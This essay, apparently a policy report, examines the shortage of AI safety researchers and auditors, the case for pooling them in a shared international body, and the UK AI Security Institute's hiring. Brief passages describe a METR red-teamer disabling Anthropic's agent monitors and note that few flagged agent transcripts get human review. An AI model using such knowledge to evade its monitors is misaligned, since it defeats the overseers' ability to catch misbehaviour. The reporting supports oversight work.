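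Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills for the stricter auditing schemes American lawmakers are considering. A bill in Massachusetts would require a yearly audit of whether each company follows its own safety practices, and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. If it covered five companies, auditors would have to do five audits and about 15 risk evaluations a year. METR, one of the few organisations that do similar work, says it is already turning down requests.

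Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". In their article, he and Chandar describe friends and colleagues leaving posts at Stanford and the University of Texas for AI companies. They worry that expertise, and the power that comes with it, is collecting in a "Silicon Tower". Both chose not to follow that path themselves, so they aren't neutral, but Irwin's reporting gives their concern some support.

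Working for a company may also influence which questions researchers ask. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* says there is already evidence that industry's dominance has affected the focus of safety research. This seems plausible even if everyone involved is honest, because a company has much more reason to study why its chatbot gives dangerous advice than whether it should have released the chatbot.

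METR tries to protect its independence by refusing money from frontier AI companies and their employees. But it accepts free compute from the companies and needs their cooperation to test unreleased models, so it is not fully independent.

The shortage of auditors might ease once the law establishes the job. Painter told Business Insider that more company employees might join METR if there were a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. He has an interest in saying so, but some people who would hesitate to join a small non-profit with an uncertain role might well take a job as an official auditor. Irwin reports that two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until there were enough independent auditors. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs audit standards, thinks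 the task is very demanding but "not … an insurmountable challenge".

### The case for keeping experts inside the companies

One objection to moving safety researchers elsewhere is that they should work next to the systems they are trying to make safe. Company staff see problems early and can change how a model is trained or delay its release, while an outside researcher can usually only recommend these steps. If ten engineers who maintain a company's safeguards left for a new laboratory in another country, millions of people would go on using the company's models while it looked for replacements. Ho and colleagues worried about this kind of loss, because experts might do more good where they already were.

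Anthropic runs software that monitors its own AI agents for serious misbehaviour. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company, with access to its internal systems, trying to beat the monitors by acting as a misbehaving agent would. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they could with an AI model's written reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat.

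An outsider could not have done this test properly from a university office, but the tester didn't need to be an Anthropic employee. The public has more reason to trust the result because METR doesn't depend on Anthropic to pay its staff. Anthropic's engineers still have to repair the monitors and update them for each new model.

The reply is therefore convincing for people who build and maintain safeguards, but much less so for people who judge whether the safeguards work. The second group also needs time inside the companies, but it needs an employer that can publish bad news without doing itself much harm. A shared body could be that employer if it paid well enough to attract experienced people and gave them enough access to keep their knowledge current. Someone who left a frontier company two years ago may know little about how its newest models work.

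## How pooling could speed up safety research, and when it would slow it down

Ho and colleagues argued that an AI Safety Project would accelerate research by "increasing its scale, resourcing and coordination". Researchers could share expensive equipment, avoid repeating each other's work, hear about results sooner and learn from better colleagues. The Project might also attract people who would otherwise have worked on something else, and bring in public money that no company or single country would spend. Each of these benefits depends on a different condition, and companies could get some of them without anyone changing employer.

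### Shared compute and engineers

A large computing cluster costs about the same to run whether one team uses it or ten. If a cluster costs $100 million a year, ten groups that each need it for five weeks could share it for $10 million each, instead of each having to find $100 million or go without. Chatham House suggested that a CERN-like body could provide data centres, high-performance computers and laboratories, which would let researchers from countries without much compute take part.

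The saving is smaller than this if the groups can rent compute for five weeks, which many can. A shared body would save more on things that are hard to rent, such as experienced engineers and a facility secure enough to hold a company's model weights.

The body might also offer researchers a larger share of its compute than a company would. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% to make models more capable and 5% for safety, so any extra compute for safety has to come from the other two uses. A body with no customers and no next model to train could use all its compute for safety. But if the company had a million chips, 5% would be 50,000, and a public cluster with fewer chips than that would have less compute for safety than the company.

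This route can work only if lack of compute is what holds the researchers back. That is true of a university group that wants to repeat alignment training on a large model, but much less true of theorists.

### Duplicated and rushed work

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI safety researchers duplicate each other's work, but structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has a good measurement. Researchers upload each result to a public database, which keeps it hidden for a few months until publication. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the upload dates to find teams that had finished the same structure without knowing about each other.

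Of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, 3,279 were in one of 1,611 such races. If each race needed only one project, the other 1,668 were surplus, or about 2.5% of all projects. The true waste was higher, because this figure leaves out teams that gave up or changed direction after a rival beat them. Still, 2.5% is much less than biologists' fears would suggest. Those Hill and Stein surveyed put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 25%, when it was about 3%. AI safety researchers may overestimate duplication too. Some duplication is also useful, because a second team may find that the first got the answer wrong.

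Competition may do more harm by making people rush. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) compared protein structures that initially looked very promising with unpromising ones. Scientists finished the promising structures more than two months faster, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality, usually by running a whole new experiment. At $120,000 per structure, this follow-up work cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion from 1971 onwards.

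The pattern was weaker in publicly funded groups whose job was to cover a wide range of proteins. Only about 20% of their structures appeared in journals, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures, so they had less reason to race. A Safety Project could copy this by paying people to do careful work without having to publish before their rivals. Its initial results might then come out later than a rival's, but other researchers could rely on them sooner. This wouldn't work if its staff still needed frequent conference papers to get their next job.

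### Exchange of findings

Ho and colleagues expected a Safety Project to have "tighter information flows". Researchers who work together can tell each other over lunch which ideas failed, something people rarely publish. They need to be free to talk, though, and a researcher on loan from a company who isn't allowed to discuss its models has much less to contribute.

Companies can also exchange findings directly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that they tell each other about safety incidents and near misses, share evaluation methods and pool some compute for testing. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal evaluations on the other's public models, without moving any staff. A shared employer would therefore speed up research only to the extent that daily contact and seeing each other's unfinished work add to these exchanges.

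Where the staff are based probably matters as well. *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) studied 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects did better when the investigators divided up responsibilities and shared what they knew, but institutional differences and distance made this harder. The number of relationships between sites also rises quickly, from ten pairs with five sites to 45 with ten. A body that gives every member country its own branch might please its funders but lose much of the benefit of pooling.

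### Strong colleagues

The best evidence that a workplace can make researchers more productive comes from the life sciences. In *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, Chandra and Xu (2025) followed nearly 40,000 scientists who changed institutions, and measured their output by publications in leading journals, weighted by citations. They attributed 50 to 60% of the variation in output between institutions to the institutions themselves rather than to the scientists who work there. This implies that scientists who move to an institution where average output is 20% higher would increase their own output by about 10 to 12%.

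Around two-thirds of the institution's effect came from star researchers. An earlier version of the paper, *Where Discovery Happens* (2025), defined stars as the top 5% of an institution's scientists by output. The size of the surrounding research cluster did not seem to matter, so a laboratory outside London or the Bay Area could be just as productive, although recruiting might be harder.

These findings support the idea of a critical mass of senior researchers, but they also suggest that an expert who leaves a strong company team for an untested laboratory could get less done there. The effects were similar for moves up and moves down, so scientists don't seem to take an institution's advantages with them. *Where Discovery Happens* also has suggestive evidence that a star's former co-authors produce less after the star leaves.

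Pooling would probably help researchers who now work in isolation the most. A researcher from one of the many tiny organisations on McAleese's list might do much better with several good senior colleagues nearby. But the international institution would first have to recruit those senior researchers, which would take them away from the junior researchers they now support.

### New recruits and public money

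Ho and colleagues hoped that the Project's international stature would draw in researchers "who would not otherwise be working on AI safety". This is the only route that directly adds people to the field, but it is also the most speculative, because a new laboratory has no reputation and they gave no evidence that the Project would attract such researchers.

Ten professors from other parts of computer science who each brought a few colleagues would be much more useful to the body than 40 recent graduates, who would need more supervision. If one senior can supervise three juniors, as in the earlier illustration, 40 new juniors would need 14 seniors.

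The case for public money is that AI safety is a public good. Everyone benefits from a method that makes AI safer, including people who didn't pay for it, so everyone has a reason to let somebody else pay. Suppose a discovery would cost $30 million and be worth $10 million to each of ten countries. No country would fund it alone, although it would be worth $100 million to them together. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that leading scientists from East and West have agreed to treat AI safety this way.

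But a shared body would have the same problem, because each country would still prefer the others to pay. Ho and colleagues suggested publishing the safety findings for everyone while letting member states own or cheaply license anything else of commercial value. That would give governments a selfish reason to join.

Pooling money also speeds up research only if the money is new and the field is short of it. If Britain paid its contribution by cutting its own institute's budget, the field might gain nothing. METR says it can raise money but can't find enough people, so a larger salary budget might only raise pay for the same few experts. Public money would probably do more good if it were spent on compute or on paying experienced people to retrain.

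### When a shared body would break even

Ho and colleagues feared that a Safety Project would take researchers from companies that need them, and some diversion seems hard to avoid. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, which supports a European laboratory, says that finding people with experience of large AI clusters will mean "importing talent from industry".

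This example uses invented numbers to show how much safety work could be lost. Suppose a new body hires 100 researchers. Sixty come from companies, where each did one researcher-year of useful safety work a year. The other 40 are new to the field and previously did none. While the body is setting up, each of the 100 produces 0.4 researcher-years a year. After two years, this rises to 0.8.

In each of the first two years, the body produces 100 × 0.4 = 40 researcher-years and the companies lose 60, a net loss of 20. From the third year, the body produces 80 a year, a net gain of 20. The field is therefore 40 researcher-years behind after two years and catches up after four.

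The result depends heavily on how many of the 100 are new to safety:

| New entrants | Net effect per year, years 1–2 | Net effect per year, from year 3 | Breaks even after | Total after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 | −20 | Never | −180 |
| 20 | −40 | 0 | Never | −80 |
| 30 | −30 | +10 | 8 years | −30 |
| 40 | −20 | +20 | 4 years | +20 |
| 50 | −10 | +30 | 2.7 years | +70 |
| 60 | 0 | +40 | Never behind | +120 |
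| 80 | +20 | +60 | Never behind | +220 |

With these assumptions, all of the gain comes from the new entrants. The 60 people from companies produce 0.8 each and never return to their old output of one. To produce a net gain, a body that only rearranged existing experts would have to make them more productive than before. If their output eventually reached 1.2 each, the body would break even after eight years with no new entrants and after 2.7 years with 40.

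The slow start is also a guess. *Quantifying the mover's advantage* (Holding, Acciai and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite among European scientists who moved to the United States. The study matched each of 1,989 early-career movers with a scientist who stayed and had the same home institution, field, gender and career stage. Over the first three years, the movers' publication output rose by 38% compared with the stayers'. Moving to a higher-ranked university explained less than a tenth of this increase, but much more of the rise in citations.

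*Researchers' mobility and its impact on scientific productivity* (Fernández-Zubieta, Geuna and Lawson, 2013), however, found that most moves reduced output in the short term. People who went from industry to academia became more productive, but only after an initial drop. *Another Roof, Another Proof*, a study of 348 biologists in Britain, found that moving helped, more so when the new institution had better resources.

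Most of these scientists joined institutions that already had equipment, colleagues and payroll staff. An output of 0.4 therefore seems too low for an expert who joins an established institute, but believable for one who joins a new laboratory.

The calculation also counts all safety work as equally useful wherever it happens. A company researcher can improve a model that millions of people use, but may never publish the method. A shared body that published nearly everything could therefore help the rest of the field before it broke even in researcher-years, although the companies would still have lost the researchers who worked on the safety of their own models.

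### Dual appointments

To reduce the loss to companies, Ho and colleagues proposed that the companies' safety researchers take dual appointments or advisory roles in the Project. If all 60 company researchers in the illustration split their time equally between their company and the body, they still produce 30 researcher-years a year for the companies. The body has the equivalent of 70 full-time staff, who produce 28 researcher-years a year during the slow start and 56 a year later. Total output is therefore two researcher-years a year lower than without pooling for the first two years and 26 a year higher afterwards, so the body breaks even in a little over two years.

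This assumes that nobody loses time by having two jobs, which is unlikely. If the 60 researchers lost a quarter of their time to switching between projects and attending two sets of meetings, the break-even point would return to four years. Dual appointments therefore look better than permanent moves as long as they take up less than a quarter of people's time in this way.

They could also keep information flowing. *The Effect of Inventor Mobility on Network Productivity* (Sharoni, 2023) describes how an inventor who moves away is a loss to old collaborators but can connect them to people they would not otherwise have met. Someone with a job in both places could make those connections without leaving the company, and would still know how its latest models work.

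Dual appointments face more serious practical difficulties. Companies that pay so much for full-time staff may refuse to share them. They would also want to protect their secrets, which might prevent a researcher from revealing that a rival's method fails. A person who owns shares in a company is a poor choice to judge whether its models are safe. Dual appointments seem best suited to general research whose results everyone can publish, and are a bad fit for audits or urgent repairs to a company's safeguards.

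Ho and colleagues thought that diverting safety researchers into a pooled institution might matter less if the practice of AI safety became separate from AI research and development. This has partly happened with evaluation, where outside groups such as METR test models that others built. Such a separation is much harder to imagine for alignment training, which changes the model itself.

### Fewer independent bets

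Nobody knows which approaches to AI safety will work, which is a reason to have several groups that think differently. Suppose five groups each try a different way of detecting deception in AI models, and each has a 20% chance of success within three years. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

The five groups could instead work under one director who makes them share an assumption about how deception works. If there is a 30% chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case they all fail, each group needs a 29% chance of success when the assumption is right to keep its overall chance at 20%. The probability that at least one group succeeds is then 0.7 × (1 − 0.714⁵), or 57%, compared with 67% for five independent groups, even though each group is as likely to succeed as before. A director who put everyone on a single approach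 would have to raise its chance of success from 20% to 67% to match the independent groups.

If an experiment needs 50 people, however, five independent groups of ten can attempt it only by pooling. The argument for keeping groups independent is therefore strongest for theory and small experiments, and weakest for work that needs a large engineering team.

Research on team size offers some evidence, but its authors disagree about the basic result. In 2019, Wu, Wang and Evans reported in *Nature* that small teams tend to disrupt science, while large teams develop existing ideas. They used a disruption index based on how later papers cite a piece of work:

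D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its sources, B is the number that cite both the work and its sources, and R is the number that cite its sources but not the work. If F is 10, B is 4 and R is 6, the score is 0.3. A high score suggests that later researchers treated the work as a new starting point.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) argued that small teams' higher disruption scores came mostly from the formula used to calculate them. Large teams cite more sources, so later papers are more likely to cite one of those sources, which lowers the score. When the researchers randomly deleted references until teams of every size had reference lists of similar length, large teams scored higher than small ones. Huang and Xie also created a new index, which compares a paper with one source at a time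 and averages the results, and larger teams were more disruptive on that index as well.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They pointed to a 1995 physics paper that reported creating an unusual state of matter in sodium, soon after another team had done so in rubidium. The paper scores −0.55 on the old index, which is consistent with extending an earlier discovery, but +0.61 on the new one, because the new index counts a minor source as heavily as the main one. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that the old index classes as developing existing work, the new one classes 106 as disruptive. When Lin and colleagues compared papers with equally long reference lists, they still found that those by larger teams were more likely to be in the bottom 5% for disruption.

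The criticism of the new index is convincing, but it doesn't explain why large teams scored higher on the old one after Huang and Xie evened out the reference lists. Both results could be true, since large teams might have a higher average score and still produce more of the lowest scores. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, add that small teams' disruptive work can take a decade or more to show its influence. If so, some of it may come too late to help with the AI systems companies are building now.

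All of these papers count how many authors a publication has, not how many people an institution employs. A laboratory with 100 researchers could run 20 teams of five. To keep the teams' choices of research independent, it could give some of them guaranteed budgets and let them ignore the director's favourite theory. Governments that want visible results from a large investment may find this hard to accept.

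### Four years at the current pace of AI

A four-year wait would be tolerable in particle physics, but it is very long in AI. METR tracks progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. METR reports that models are quickly improving at the skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

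If the time horizon grew tenfold each year, it would be 10,000 times as long after four years. The LessWrong post predicted that progress would slow down in 2026 or 2027, and such a long extrapolation is not a reliable forecast. But even at the earlier rate of threefold a year, the time horizon would grow 81-fold in four years. A model that started at eight hours would reach 648 hours, or about four months of full-time work for one person.

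A research plan written before the body opened could be badly out of date by the time the body had made up for the time lost in setting it up. METR has already had this problem with its own tests. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time horizon estimates took people eight hours or less. METR had to add longer tasks as the models improved.

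The delay also makes early losses more important than later gains. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* treats safety knowledge as reducing every later hazard, which is a reason to acquire it early. But later researchers will have more compute and better AI tools, so they may achieve more in a year. If the case for early work is stronger, and each researcher-year is worth 20% less than one done a year earlier, the body in the main illustration would take about 5.7 years to break even.

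Shortening the slow start would let the body break even much sooner. With 40 new entrants, it loses 20 researcher-years annually during the slow period and gains 20 annually afterwards, so it breaks even after twice the length of that period. If it reached full speed in six months, it would break even after one year. A body that opened inside an existing institute, with compute and senior staff already there, might manage this, but one that had to build its own laboratory and recruit its first managers probably wouldn't.

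## What government AI institutes show about hiring and sharing experts

The UK AI Security Institute comes closest to testing whether a shared international body could recruit safety experts. It is a national institute, but it hires researchers from many countries. It pays them from public funds and competes for them with AI companies that can pay far more.

### How Britain recruited more than 100 technical staff

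The UK's AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) of government money, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff alone, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. DSIT, the science ministry that runs it, says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

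The institute did this without matching company pay. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), which is less than the lowest salary METR advertises for a researcher. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some told The New York Times they saw the job as a "tour of duty". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries.

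The ministry's pension contribution, 28.97% of salary, closes part of the gap. It would add £42,000 a year to a £145,000 salary, for a total of about $251,000. But a researcher who plans to stay for two years may not care much about a British pension.

The government has been more flexible about pay for senior jobs. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Chief Research Officer* offered £230,000 to £240,000 for a scientist to lead the institute's research. The director, who runs the institute jointly with this person, would get between £100,000 and £162,500, according to the institute's *Director AISI*. The director general in charge of AI across the ministry would earn no more than £174,000, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. The ministry was willing to pay the scientist about a third more than the director general above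 them. A shared body would probably need the same freedom over pay, and its member governments would have to agree to it.

People who join a government AI institute may have to give up shares in AI companies as well as salary. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Ignoring dilution from later fundraising, shares worth $100,000 at the first valuation would be worth $22.5 million at the second. A body that judged AI companies would have to ask recruits from those companies to give up their shares too, and some of the people it most wanted would refuse.

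### Changing the hiring rules

British law normally requires the civil service to fill jobs through fair and open competition. Leading AI researchers are used to a much faster process, and usually start work about a week after applying. In 2024 the institute took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rules.

The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a "class approval", in which the Commission agrees in advance to a type of job and a way of assessing candidates for it. The institute can then appoint anyone who meets those conditions without asking permission each time. It must report its appointments regularly, and the Commission publishes the senior ones. Candidates still go through several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission began with a small number of posts, raised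 the limit once it trusted the process, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

The regulator, the Civil Service Commission, acknowledges that the ordinary system doesn't work for these jobs. Its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field where the civil service "simply struggles to recruit". The founders of a shared body could write faster rules from the start, an advantage over most government departments. However, they would have to satisfy several governments, some of which might want a guaranteed share of the jobs for their own citizens.

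Britain has avoided that restriction for technical staff. The AI Security Institute says it can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas, although non-technical recruits must meet the civil service's nationality rules. An American leads its red team, having chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. So a single country can gather experts from around the world without a treaty, but the experts' home countries get no say in what they work on and may lose people they need.

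### Who joined, and for how long

The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, is the kind of senior researcher a new laboratory would need to recruit first. In *Why I joined AISI*, he describes leading the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before taking a government job. He argues that coordination is important and under-resourced. An AI company would find it hard to match that reason for joining a public body by offering more money.

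Researchers may worry that joining a government means giving up research, but a government institute can do research of its own. *Reflections on AISI* recounts how its writer, who came from DeepMind, expected to set technical safety research aside and advise on policy, then found that the institute did technical research. It describes the institute's early work on AI control, which means safeguards designed to hold even if a model is trying to get round them. No company had such safeguards in place at the time, so one team simulated the defences and another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind.

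Many senior recruits came on short appointments. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people at the institute, all on 24-month temporary appointments, including the heads of testing and alignment, several engineers and a chief information security officer. The list covers only people with a senior grade or salary and leaves out names withheld for confidentiality, so it does not show what share of the whole staff had such appointments.

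Two-year terms can create a lot of extra recruiting, though some staff may stay longer. If an institute has 100 people and all leave after two years, it has to hire 50 a year to stay the same size. If half stay for a second term, the average stay is three years and the institute has to hire about 33 people a year.

Short stays would be especially harmful if recruits took a long time to become productive. In the earlier break-even illustration, a new body's staff did less safety work during its first two years. If that was because each person had to learn the job, and they all left as soon as they had learned it, the body's output would stay at that lower level permanently. With 40 new entrants among its 100 staff, the field would lose 20 researcher-years every year.

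Short stays have some advantages, though. An evaluator's knowledge of the newest models goes out of date quickly, and returning to a company after two years can refresh it. The evaluator may also bring back a better understanding of what governments need. Two-year terms seem reasonable for people who test models, but they are much less suitable for long theoretical research programmes.

The institute's leadership has changed quickly too. Its former director, Oliver Ilott, became the ministry's interim director general for AI in August 2025. Adam Beaumont, previously a top AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026. In September the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became vice-chair and took on a second role as security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By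 the end of November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Ilott and Leung stayed close to the institute's work, so their experience wasn't wasted, but the moves suggest that a government with few technical experts will keep giving them other jobs.

### Does a lack of people limit the institute?

The New York Times describes recruiting as a challenge for the institute. When the ministry asked the Commission for class approvals, the ministry said it couldn't find the necessary skills elsewhere in government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them.

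On the other hand, the AI Security Institute says it is growing quickly. Its job board at one point had eight listings, and at least four of them invited people to express interest in a team or role instead of advertising an ordinary vacancy. That could mean the institute will take good people whenever it finds them, or that it has few funded posts to fill. None of this shows a shortage as clearly as the complaint from METR's leaders that they turn work away for lack of staff.

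The institute's most prominent recent statement was about the speed of AI development. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026, and the government published their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. Burnham read two passages to a committee of MPs, according to the transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Neither passage mentions recruitment, nor does the longer summary of the letter in a German blog post, *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026).

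But that summary does include figures relevant to how many experts are needed. About 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on an internal platform at Anthropic. Automated monitoring flagged around 100,000 of their transcripts, and people looked at about 50, or one in 2,000. Doubling the number of reviewers would raise this to one in 1,000, so even a very successful recruitment drive would leave almost all flagged transcripts unread by a human.

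Burnham told the committee that independent specialists should check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps from inside the companies. Under this plan, Britain would need experts for those posts as well as for the institute's own research.

### The American and European bodies

The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has much less money. The New York Times put its 2026 funding at about $10 million. Britain's $480 million appears to cover several years, but even spread over ten years it would come to $48 million a year, nearly five times the American figure.

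A budget of $10 million would pay about 28 researchers $350,000 each, the middle of METR's advertised range, and leave nothing for compute or offices. McAleese guessed that the American centre had ten staff in 2025. That may be too low, since his figure for Britain was too low by half, but $10 million could not support a team close to the size of Britain's.

The small budget is probably the main reason for the difference, but there may be others. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), an opinion article, calls for the American government to rebuild its expertise. The centre's capacity also matters to other countries. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and Britain regained access after 17 days. If that happened again, a shortage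 of American reviewers could delay the British institute's work.

There is less evidence about the European AI Office, essentially just McAleese's count of 50 people in 2025. The Office enforces the EU's AI law, so it needs lawyers and policy specialists as well as people who can test models. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many engineers it has, and a worse one to whether it tried and failed to hire more.

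Other countries also might not find Britain's success easy to repeat. The institute is in London, where Google DeepMind is based, so some experienced recruits could change jobs without moving. It advertises substantial computing resources and priority access to top models, which few other public employers could offer. And it was hiring before most other countries had an institute.

If each of the ten members of the international network wanted 100 technical staff, they would need 1,000 people, more than the 900 or so technical safety researchers who probably existed worldwide in 2025. Some could come from other fields, but the members can't all copy Britain at once by hiring existing specialists. Most would have to rely on work done by the others.

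### Shared tests, tools and advice

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, already share some of this work. They run joint tests and have agreed on common guidance for evaluation. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, promised that the UK would publish best practice at the network's July meeting. She said many countries wanted to learn from the British institute, and named France, Germany and Canada among the "middle powers" it would work with, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

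This is the weakest form of pooling. Taking part in one test wouldn't teach an institute without engineers to run the next one alone.

Shared software may have provided more practical help than the joint tests did. The British institute publishes Inspect, a free framework for setting up and running tests on AI models. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If five institutes would each have needed three engineers for a year to build something similar, Inspect has saved them 15 engineer-years, minus the time it took to learn. Those numbers are invented, but the saving is likely to be real, because each new user adds very little work for the original developers. Inspect also makes it easier for staff to move between institutes, since they already know the tools.

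Britain has also given advice, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it often helped other countries set up similar organisations. Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute the following year. Australia might have done so anyway, but a visit like this takes only a few days of an expert's time and can help another country avoid mistakes.

### The UK–Canada agreement

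On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an AI safety partnership first announced in May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular discussions of new capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, and work on common security standards. The two governments will also be "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities".

The announcement includes no staff numbers, start date or budget. After more than two years of partnership, the governments are still only exploring staff exchanges, as Britain was with the United States in 2024. Until an exchange takes place, the agreement is another form of information sharing.

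An exchange could be useful here, since Canada's institute has no recorded experience of running the models in the network's joint tests. Two Canadian engineers could spend six months on a British testing team and take that experience home. Supervising them would take at most one engineer-year of British staff time, even if each needed a full-time supervisor. However, security vetting might prevent them from seeing the most sensitive work, and both governments would have to lend people they have few of.

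Under the agreement, Britain and Canada will also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This lets them exchange findings that would be dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. But six of the network's ten members are outside the alliance: the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. A shared body with members from both groups would have to decide whether all of its staff could read its most important results.

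### The Paris declaration

Governments, companies and non-profits took a more open approach in the declaration they signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. They agreed to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to set up a public repository. The repository "could" hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results, according to the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada.

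A repository like this might save time if people kept it up to date. An institute that wanted to test a model for fraud could start with another institute's tasks and see which ones had not produced useful results. A standard format would also help it tell whether results differed because of the models' behavior or because of the testers' settings.

The first signatories included Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The British and American governments and Google did not sign. Others can still join, but without Britain the repository would have no commitment from the largest government testing team. Even if Britain joined, its institute might contribute less than its size suggests, because it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

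### The Alignment Project

The British institute has shared its money more widely than its staff. Its Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In March 2026 a minister described it to Parliament as a "funding consortium" distributing up to £27 million, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By June, it had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world, according to the institute's advertisement for a chief research officer.

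The grants average about £450,000 per team. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year with overheads, each grant pays for three researcher-years and the whole fund pays for 180. If half of the money went to people who would have done the same safety research anyway, the fund would add only 90 researcher-years of new research.

Nobody has to emigrate or leave a university to take part, so the fund can reach academics who would never apply for a job at a new laboratory. It can also support many approaches. But it can't easily provide daily contact with senior colleagues or the shared facilities of a single laboratory.

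Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should not become a research funder, because it should save its technical staff for work that only it can do. This is a fair worry, but funding research may take little staff time. If choosing and advising each team took ten weeks of an expert's time, 60 teams would take 600 weeks, or about 13 staff-years. That would be worthwhile even if it added only 90 researcher-years, unless the time came from the few people who could test a dangerous new model.

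### What moved between countries

Of the arrangements below, only the Alignment Project has given researchers substantial funding, and there is no published record of any arrangement moving staff between institutes.

| Arrangement | Degree of pooling | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network | Shared findings and joint tests | Stay with their own institutes | No common research budget announced |
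| Inspect | Shared software | Stay where they are | None, but users save on development |
| UK–Canada agreement | Shared findings, with secondments a possibility | Exchanges still under discussion | None announced |
| Paris declaration | Shared methods and a planned repository | None | None announced |
| Alignment Project | Joint funding of separate teams | Stay where they are | Around £27 million |

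None of the five is a common employer. The British institute comes closest in practice because its teams include people of several nationalities, but a single government pays them and sets their priorities.

There is also no published measurement of whether any of these arrangements made safety research faster. The institutes could fairly easily record the staff hours for each joint test and the days from choosing a model to publishing the results, then compare them with similar tests that one institute ran alone. They could also ask new users of Inspect how long their first evaluation took.

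The best recent example of speed is the British institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos. Working alone, the institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, although it may have started testing earlier. No other government body outside the United States had access. The institute already had experienced staff, working tools and permission to use the model, so it didn't have to wait for partners to agree on a method. A joint test might have produced results that more governments trusted, but it would probably have taken longer.

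## What access to models a shared body would need

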